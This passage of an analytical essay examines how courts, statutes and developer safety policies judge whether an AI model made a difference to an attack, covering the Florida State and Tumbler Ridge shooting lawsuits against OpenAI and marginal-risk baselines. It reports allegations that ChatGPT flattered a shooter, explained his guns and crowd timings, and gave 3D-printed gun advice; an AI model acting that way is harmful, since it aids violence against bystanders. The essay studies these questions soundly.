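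Concordia AI and Z.AI mention two partial replacements for logs. Developers can put hidden marks in a model or its output to help investigators trace them, although a determined attacker can remove the marks. Developers can also study misuse of similar models behind APIs to infer how people misuse open-weight models. That may show which kinds of attack to expect, but not what happened in a particular case.

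Open-weight models have one advantage for investigators, which is that copies remain available, whereas a provider can change or retire a model behind an API, as Anthropic did with one of the models in the bird flu case. If investigators recover the attacker's prompts and know which version he used, they can rerun the prompts on that version and have an expert assess the answers. They could also put the same prompts to the attacker's best substitute, which would directly test what he gained from the model he chose.

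### More testing for models closer to the frontier

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI proposed that the amount of testing before an open-weight release should depend on how the model compares with the best closed models.

| Capability of the open-weight model | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
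| Level with it | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests, with self-regulation by developers and users |

The proposal is based on marginal risk. Testing is expensive, so it makes sense to focus it on the releases that could add the most risk. Z.AI has an interest in the result because it publishes open-weight models and the proposal would set the lightest requirements for those furthest behind.

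The closed frontier is a doubtful baseline for attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. An open-weight model that only matches the frontier could give them a new capability, yet it would get just the middle of the three levels of testing. Concordia AI and Z.AI recognise this problem elsewhere in their framework by recommending stricter capability limits for open-weight models, because people can remove the safeguards. They also recommend suspending any release that crosses certain fixed danger lines, whatever closed models can do. The three levels would therefore determine how thoroughly to test a model, and a poor result could still stop its release.

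But a developer that uses only simplified tests might not discover that its model has crossed such a line. Closed models keep improving, so a model well below the frontier today may be more capable than the best closed model of a year ago. The gap to the frontier also varies by subject, as Kimi K3's results show, and the proposal sets no cut-off in months or test points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind at release on Raschka's index, so a developer could call it either level with the frontier or below it. Comparing models separately in biology and hacking, and including fine-tuned versions of each model, would make the levels harder to dispute.

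Concordia AI and Z.AI also suggest releasing models in stages, because continuous monitoring is hardly possible once people have downloaded a model. Z.AI says it first gave GLM-5.3 to approved security partners, then offered wider access and an API, and published the parameters only after completing its safety tests. While a model is available only through an API, its developer can log misuse and still decide not to publish the parameters. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro this way for 12 days before publishing the parameters, which is little time to notice the kind of misuse that took Anthropic weeks or months to uncover.

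## Lawsuits and statutes: when the information was already public

Relatives of people who died in two mass shootings have sued OpenAI over the shooters' use of ChatGPT. In one of the cases, OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT gave only information that was already public, which implies that the attacker could have learned the same things without it. No court had ruled on this counterfactual argument by early December 2026, but ordinary legal tests of causation and several AI statutes give some idea of how far it could succeed.

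### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with murder and attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*.

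Florida police obtained Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, describes them at length in her *Complaint* (2026), the federal lawsuit she filed on 10 May, and quotes some of ChatGPT's answers in full. She is a party to the case, and no court has yet tested her account of what the conversations meant or what Ikner did.

Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months about homework, loneliness, depression, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked how many victims a shooting would need to make the national news, and ChatGPT gave an estimate. He asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT said weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at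 the university and what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT answered both questions and did not refer the conversation to a human reviewer.

She also alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner, fed his delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change. The answers she quotes are factual in tone, so evidence for this allegation would have to come from the rest of the logs. By her own account, ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline.

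Florida had already opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that prosecutors had reviewed the logs to see whether ChatGPT "aided or abetted" the crime, and had subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the chatbot had "offered significant advice to the shooter" (full remark in Observer Local News, *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*). His statement is a prosecutor's view after an initial review, not a finding.

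OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual answers "with information that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", and that it had not encouraged illegal or harmful activity. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that when OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Joshi's suit, it also argued that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal obligation to alert anyone.

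Florida followed in June with a civil suit that accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A survivor of the shooting also sued in August. In September, in the latest reported ruling in the Florida cases, a federal judge returned the state's suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling settled which court should hear the case but did not decide causation.

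### But-for cause and substantial factor

An act is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In a civil case, the claimant has to show that the act was more likely than not a but-for cause, which is why some courts have used the doubling-of-risk rule, under which the act must have more than doubled the risk of the harm.

In a negligence case, the court considers what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, not if its product had never existed. Joshi has to identify something OpenAI should have done, such as refusing certain questions or having a person review the conversations, and show that her husband would probably have lived if OpenAI had done it. She could win on one alleged failure even if she loses on another.

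Joshi alleges that OpenAI's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the killing. Courts developed this test partly for cases with more than one sufficient cause. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, but it would be absurd to say that neither caused the damage. Under the substantial factor test, a court can treat each fire as a cause.

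A "substantial factor" test usually still includes the counterfactual. Florida's standard jury instructions require both that the negligence contributed substantially to the loss and that the loss would not have occurred but for the negligence. California's instructions define a substantial factor as one that is more than remote or trivial, and add that conduct does not ordinarily count as one if the same harm would have occurred without it.

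An unused search engine also differs from the second fire, because that fire reached the house, while a website the attacker never opened contributed nothing to the attack. A company that points to such a website is making a but-for argument about what the attacker would have done, so it isn't enough that he could have found the page. The claimant has the burden of proof, but a jury may reasonably doubt that a particular person would have looked, found the right page and understood it in time.

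Companies also make but-for arguments that have nothing to do with information. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused a 16-year-old's suicide because the boy had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. In a case about an attack, the equivalent argument would be that the attacker had already decided to kill.

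### Foreseeability and the attacker's own crime

A but-for cause is not enough for liability. If the allegations are true, Ikner's stepmother's guns were presumably a but-for cause of the shooting, and so was the university's decision to admit him. Courts narrow down the causes that count by asking whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable.

Causation is harder for the claimant to prove when someone else deliberately commits a crime. The traditional view was that the crime broke the chain of causation, so only the criminal was liable. Courts now tend to ask whether the crime was foreseeable. If a landlord leaves the front door lock broken and a burglar walks in, the landlord isn't excused, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Under Florida's jury instructions, a defendant can be liable despite another person's later act if that act was reasonably foreseeable and the defendant's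 negligence contributed substantially to the loss.

Brown (2026) defends OpenAI in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral answers to questions that did not obviously come from someone planning murder. That is persuasive for any single question, because thousands of people have innocent reasons to ask when a student union is busy or how a gun works. But Joshi argues that anyone who read the conversations together would have recognised the danger. To judge that, a court would need to know the order and timing of the messages, and how many harmless users send a similar mix. If a system that flagged Ikner would also have flagged 10,000 people who never hurt anyone, it is harder to say that OpenAI should have foreseen his attack.

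Under criminal law, an accomplice's help need not have been necessary to the crime. In *State v. Tally*, an 1894 Alabama case, the court held that it is enough for the help to have made the crime easier, even if the crime would have happened anyway. Public availability is therefore a weaker defense to a charge of aiding and abetting than to a claim of negligence. But an accomplice generally has to intend to help, and it would be hard to prove that OpenAI intended to help a murderer. Uthmeier has said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. He is assuming intent, which a prosecutor would have to prove on the part of someone at the company.

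### Testing the public-information defence

OpenAI's statement about public sources may well be true of every fact that ChatGPT gave Ikner, but it addresses only one part of the causal question, whether he could have obtained those facts elsewhere. A chatbot can also make a difference by selecting the relevant facts, fitting them to the user's circumstances, correcting mistakes, saving time or encouraging the user to go ahead. Web pages containing the same facts are no evidence about encouragement, and only partial evidence about the other effects.

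How much each matters depends on the case. In the Florida allegations, selection seems to have mattered little. Ikner asked short factual questions, most of which a search engine would probably have answered within a minute. As a student at the university, he may well have already known that the union was busy at lunchtime. Joshi alleges that Ikner arrived at a campus car park at about 11:00 and began the attack at about 11:57. That timing fits the answer he got, but it also fits a student's ordinary knowledge of the campus, or an hour of hesitation.

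The answers about the guns were more tailored to him, since ChatGPT identified the guns from his photographs. But he could have read the name on a gun and looked up the manual. Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT told him how to load and fire the shotgun, and that it did not fire when he tried to use it. He went back to his car for the handgun. So even if all of this is true, the advice about operating the shotgun did not cause any deaths, and her claim has to rest on the handgun, the timing or the effect of the conversations on his state of mind.

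Speed matters if the attacker had little time. Joshi alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT about the shotgun just before he got out of his car. Finding a manual or a video on the same phone might have taken a few minutes longer. Those minutes could have mattered if he was close to changing his mind or someone was about to notice him, but Joshi alleges neither.

Encouragement is the most important of these for her case, because the defence about public sources does not touch it. OpenAI recognised this by denying encouragement separately. Some invented figures show how much can depend on it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an attacker would have found equivalent facts elsewhere, and a 60% chance that he would have gone ahead without months of supportive conversation. If the two are independent, the chance that the attack would have happened anyway is

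0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

and the chance that it would not is 0.43. Without any effect of encouragement, the second figure would be only 0.05. Proof that every fact was on the internet would raise the 95% to 100%, and the result would hardly change. If the chance that he would have gone ahead were 50% instead of 60%, the claimant would pass the civil threshold, with a probability of about 0.53.

The uplift trials did not test encouragement, so they provide no figure to replace that 60%. A court would have to rely on the conversations, Ikner's other messages and expert witnesses, who would probably disagree. An attacker's own account might help, though someone facing the death penalty has a reason to blame a chatbot.

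The defence is stronger when the attacker is skilled, the facts are simple and the logs contain short questions with short answers. It is weaker when a model has spent hours diagnosing a user's failed attempts. Someone can publish every principle of chemistry or network security without telling a novice why his own attempt went wrong. In the trial of computer-based biology tasks described earlier, novices with models did much better than novices who could search the same public internet, so the existence of a public source did not mean that people without a model would find and use it. (That trial measured test answers, so it is no evidence about what Ikner would have done with a search engine.)

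A court could also dismiss a case without considering any of this. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Joshi has replied that it does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, Florida federal judge Anne Conway was not prepared, at an early stage, to treat a model's output as speech. Futurism quotes her as saying the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Another judge might disagree, and if ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, it may not matter whether they made the attack worse.

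### Tumbler Ridge and the failure to warn

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff discussed whether to tell the police and decided against it. She later opened a second account.

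Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. The victims and families accuse it of negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police about the banned account. An apology is not an admission that the law required a warning or that a warning would have prevented the attack.

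The central complaint is that OpenAI had information about Van Rootselaar and did not pass it on. That information was not public, so whether she could have found ChatGPT's answers in a library is irrelevant to this complaint. (Joshi makes a similar claim in her suit, but does not allege that OpenAI's staff had reviewed Ikner's account before the attack.) Public availability could still matter for other parts of the case. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case by IT之家, cites *Mother Jones* magazine as reporting that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to make a 3D-printed gun. If she acted on that advice, the court might need to ask where else she could have got it.

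OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to warn. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, except in certain relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it does not have the same duty as a therapist. If the court agrees, it could dismiss the negligence claim over the failure to warn without deciding what a warning would have achieved.

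If the case goes further, the counterfactual will depend on what the police would have done with a warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that officers would have acted on a report in June 2025, and a 60% chance that their action would have prevented an attack nearly eight months later. The chance that a warning would have prevented the attack is then 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, which is below even although each step is more likely than not. Real figures would depend on what OpenAI could have told the police, what the police already knew about her and what powers they had.

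Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September. In a motion that became public with fewer redactions on 7 December, the company stated that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the claimants of quoting selectively from the conversations. The totals are evidence that the safeguards worked much of the time, but they don't show what she got from the answers ChatGPT did give. They could also help the claimants, since 1,800 refusals might have been a warning sign.

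OpenAI adds that after a series of cautious replies, she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is unusually direct evidence of substitution, at least of her intention to switch, and it supports the argument that stricter refusals by OpenAI alone might not have stopped her from getting help. But it does little to answer the claim about the police, because a police visit would have affected her whichever chatbot she was using.

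The claimants and OpenAI both rely on the logs, and more of them are becoming public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the conversations quoted in the court papers, partly because the press had already published many of them. She allowed the parties to remove references to third parties and specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The full logs remain under discussion. The court may never weigh them, because the defendants have also asked it to leave the case to a more convenient court.

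### How statutes write in the counterfactual

Joshi and the Tumbler Ridge families rely mostly on general principles that courts developed long before AI. Some legislators writing laws for the most capable models have included a comparison with other sources in their definition of the harms covered. The table gives the key wording from three texts in California and one in the EU.

| Text | Link between model and harm | Treatment of other sources |
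|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, first version (February 2024) | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Part of the same comparison |
| SB 1047, final version (August 2024) | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model | Excludes information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Model would "materially contribute" to the harm | Excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form" |
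| EU AI Act (2024) | Incident "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm | No such exclusion |

SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and similar harms. Its first version defined a "hazardous capability" by how much harder the harm would be to cause without "a covered model", meaning any model large enough for the bill to cover. The baseline for this counterfactual test was therefore a world with no such models. A developer could have defended its model by arguing that search engines, textbooks or smaller models would do the same job, but not by arguing that a rival's equally large model would.

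The legislature replaced this wording before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In the final version, information did not count if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models. That baseline is more favorable to the victim than one based only on whether a public source exists, because a paper that only a virologist could find or understand might be public without being reasonably accessible to an ordinary person.

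SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed acts, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured 35 people, would not meet the casualty threshold or involve any of the listed acts.

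A material contribution is probably easier to show than a but-for cause. In the earlier example, an intruder gets the same working code from two models. Neither model is necessary, but a court could well decide that the model whose code the intruder used contributed materially. SB 53 does not define material contribution, so courts or regulators will have to decide how large a contribution must be.

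The exclusion for public information reintroduces the counterfactual test, with two limits. The information must be accessible from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use a competitor's chatbot as its baseline. It must also be available there in a substantially similar form. Arguably, facts scattered across 30 websites are not in a similar form to a finished plan that combines them, and a general manual is not in a similar form to advice on a user's own failed experiment. On that reading, much of what GAO's investigators obtained would fall outside the exclusion, even though GAO accepted that the information was not new. A developer could reply that each part of the plan was public and that combining them is easy. The wording allows both arguments, and there is no reported decision on it.

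The exclusion also covers only information. If an agent breaks into a network by itself, its developer can't avoid the definition by pointing out that the method was in a textbook, because the agent did more than supply information. SB 53 separately excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

New York's RAISE Act took a more traditional approach at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 adapted the courts' tests for an intervening crime. Harm inflicted by a human counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm", the human's act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

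Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and in 2026 they replaced that definition with one modelled closely on California's. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also based on material contribution. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. In both states, a developer may therefore have to judge its model's contribution long before investigators finish reconstructing an attack.

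The EU requires less certainty about causation before a report is due. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

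The word "indirectly" can cover cases where a human decision comes between the model's output and the harm, but it is less clear that a user's crime counts as an incident of the AI system if the system worked as designed. If it does count, a developer could not refuse to report it merely because the model's answer was also on the web, since the act's definition of a serious incident has no exception for cases where the information was public.

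A low threshold makes sense for reporting. If a regulator required proof that an attack would have failed without the model, it would get few reports, and get them late. It would also miss the cases in which the model made little difference, which it needs to estimate how often models matter. But a report filed under the EU's rules shows only that the developer thought a causal link was reasonably likely. A victim who cited the report in a lawsuit would still have to prove the link by the court's own test.

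## The dispute over judging models against what already exists

Under California's SB 53, a developer can't excuse its model for providing dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would also have provided it. But several developers' safety policies take rivals' models into account, and some let the company weaken its safeguards because of them. Critics fear that total risk could then rise without any company breaking its own rules.

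### The case for marginal risk

Restrictions on a model burden its legitimate users, so defenders of marginal risk as a standard argue that restrictions should target harm they can prevent. If a model only repeats what a search engine finds within a minute, a refusal hardly hinders an attacker, but it does hinder a chemistry student or a security engineer. Kapoor and Bommasani's framework applies this reasoning to open-weight models.

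The US government did the same in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered the previous October. NTIA compared the risks and benefits of open-weight models with those of closed models and existing technology such as the internet. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for the future. It recommended leaving the models unrestricted while the government gathered evidence and prepared to act if the risks grew. This conclusion was about the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* recorded broad agreement on comparing open release with existing alternatives.

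Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Catastrophes are too rare to provide good data on their probability, but researchers can still compare one model with another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, and less for new ones, such as AI systems escaping human control. It also recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

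Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds an argument about competition. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument isn't wrong just because it suits a company that wants to keep competing, but it does need close examination for that reason.

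### How small increases add up

The main objection is that the baseline rises as new models are released. In a hypothetical example, a regulator approves a model only if it raises attackers' chance of success by no more than two percentage points over the best model already available. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, and each of ten successive releases adds one point. All ten would be approved, although together they raise the success rate to 11%.

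| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Tenth | 10% | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten models pass, even though successful attacks rise from 10 to 110 a year, assuming 1,000 attempts a year. The third model would have failed if the regulator had kept comparing each model with a world without AI.

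Whether a model passes a per-release limit also depends on how its developer divides up progress. A model that added six points would fail, but its developer could instead release three versions that each add two points, and all three would pass.

The same thing happens when investigators look back at an attack. If an attacker succeeded with the tenth model, the probability that he would have failed with the ninth is at least 1 − 10/11, or 9%. The probability that he would have failed without any AI model is at least 1 − 1/11, or 91%. If the models never mislead anyone, these figures are exact. The tenth developer could then truthfully say that its model probably made no difference, even though the attack would very likely have failed without AI.

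*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep", and OpenAI's researchers raised the same concern when they tested gpt-oss.

The example assumes that defenders don't improve their security. If companies used each new model to repair their software, the success rate might stay at 2% or 3%, and the ten approvals would have done little damage. But a regulator that compared each model only with the previous one would not know whether the rate had stayed low.

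### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, names these two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the existing models that add most to the risk. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

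It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what affects the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last is the hardest, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. If several of the ten models in the example were open-weight, a regulator who decided at 11% that the risk was too high could not bring it back to 1% by restricting models alone.

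Deciding about one model requires the post-AI figure, while setting rules for the whole industry requires the pre-AI figure, so developers could publish both. Suppose another developer releases an eleventh model, exactly as useful to attackers as the tenth. It adds ten points to the pre-AI baseline and fails that test, but blocking it would prevent nothing if every attacker can use the tenth. It passes the post-AI test because it adds nothing to what attackers already have, but that doesn't show whether a success rate of 11% is tolerable.

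A post-AI baseline also needs a rule about the developer's own existing models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether to include them. If a company compares a new API model with its previous one, it measures the effect of the upgrade but leaves out the risk from the model it already offers, which it could still withdraw.

Counting models that rivals have not yet released causes a further problem. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that would add five points, and the second release would add nothing more. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, each calculates a marginal risk of zero, but together they add five points. They can prevent the increase only if both hold back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this way of counting could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

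### Clauses about competitors

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table covers five of the six and gives the Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft texts as they stood that month.

| Company | Date of text | How other developers' models count |
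|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It may cite rivals' risks to justify going ahead, subject to extra reporting and approval |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
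| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift over available tools, including open-weight models |

To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

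OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The promise to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly apply to this judgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence OpenAI's original standard without any formal change to announce. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal such an influence.

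OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. It was still using the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in hacking.

Anthropic's exception has grown. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could weaken its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and says the earlier version committed it to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, but this description leaves out the exception.

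Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to on its own. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how that affected its decision, and describe the benefits and its efforts to secure regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

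Anthropic has also promised that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with models able to automate AI research have contained the catastrophic risks, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models until it can. This commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors has failed to contain the risks.

Google DeepMind's clause is easier to defend because it covers security against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to allow comparisons with open models for security but is less clear about other safeguards.

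Taken literally, Meta's definition oddly implies that once any company has released a model that makes a catastrophe possible, an equally capable model from Meta could not meet the critical threshold, because the catastrophe could happen without it. If two companies released such models on the same day, neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

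### When weaker safeguards would add risk

A company that wants to copy a rival's weaker safeguards has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Public test results may exaggerate what a rival's model can do, and outsiders can't see all of its safeguards. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model had passed the company's danger threshold.

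Total misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers already knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. Models are often imperfect substitutes for each other, and two models may have complementary strengths. A well-known chatbot with weak safeguards could also attract attackers who had never heard of the rival.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, a second one that does the same will harm people who never used the first. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues imagine two models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model.

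Weakening safeguards could also increase a company's legal liability. A company that had already recognised a risk and protected against it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Precautions at any one mine would not have saved him, but some courts would hold every mine liable. A developer's argument that the attacker would have used a rival's model might fail for the same reason.

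### Notice, fixed dates and limits on total risk

Public notice lets outsiders check a company's reasoning, and a company may hesitate to announce that it is weakening its safeguards. But notice alone doesn't let anyone stop the change, and each announcement could give the next company evidence that its rivals have lowered their standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't specify by how much. If the rival blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 25% and still keep that promise, although this would probably break the condition about overall risk.

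A fixed reference date keeps the baseline from moving. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, keeps the company's 2021 baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. AI improved more between those dates than it ordinarily does in two years, because GPT-4 came out in 2023. A model could therefore show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's.

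With a fixed date, researchers find it harder each year to recruit a realistic comparison group, and once every leading model exceeds the threshold, the comparison no longer helps anyone choose between them. A company can also use a fixed date for one decision and a moving baseline for another. For example, OpenAI uses 2021 tools to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its competitor clause could still let it lower the safeguards that a dangerous model requires.

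Other industries set absolute limits on risk, which do not change when a competitor has a poor safety record. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

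But even these limits apply to each flight-hour or plant, so total risk still grows with the size of the industry. At a rate of one in a billion per flight-hour, 100 million flight-hours a year would produce an average of 0.1 such failures, and 200 million would produce 0.2. If AI models each had a similar limit, total risk could still rise as developers released more of them.

A limit on the total would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among developers. With a ceiling of five points above the pre-AI baseline, the first five models in the example would use up the allowance, and the sixth developer would have to stop even if its model was no worse than the others. Regulators would also need a credible estimate of the total, which measuring marginal risk was meant to make unnecessary.

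Companies have partly changed their approach. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If such standards bound every developer, there would be much less reason for competitor clauses. Anthropic believes third-party oversight of all relevant developers is the best way to enforce shared standards, but neither company can create that system alone.

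### Who has to prove uplift

When trials are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. NTIA put it on those who wanted restrictions when it recommended leaving open-weight models unrestricted while the evidence was insufficient. OpenAI has sometimes done the reverse with its own models, treating them as past a danger threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. Anthropic also put the burden on developers when it recommended that the industry make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely.

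With a trial the size of Active Site's, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. The trial found no significant uplift in completing the core laboratory tasks, so it would not be enough to prove uplift. But the confidence interval for the risk ratio extended up to 2.62, so a developer could not use it to rule out a doubling.

Nobody can prove that the effect is exactly zero, but a developer could try to show that it is below some limit, R. If the model really has no effect, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is roughly

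n ≈ 2 × (1 − p) ÷ p × (2.8 ÷ ln R)²

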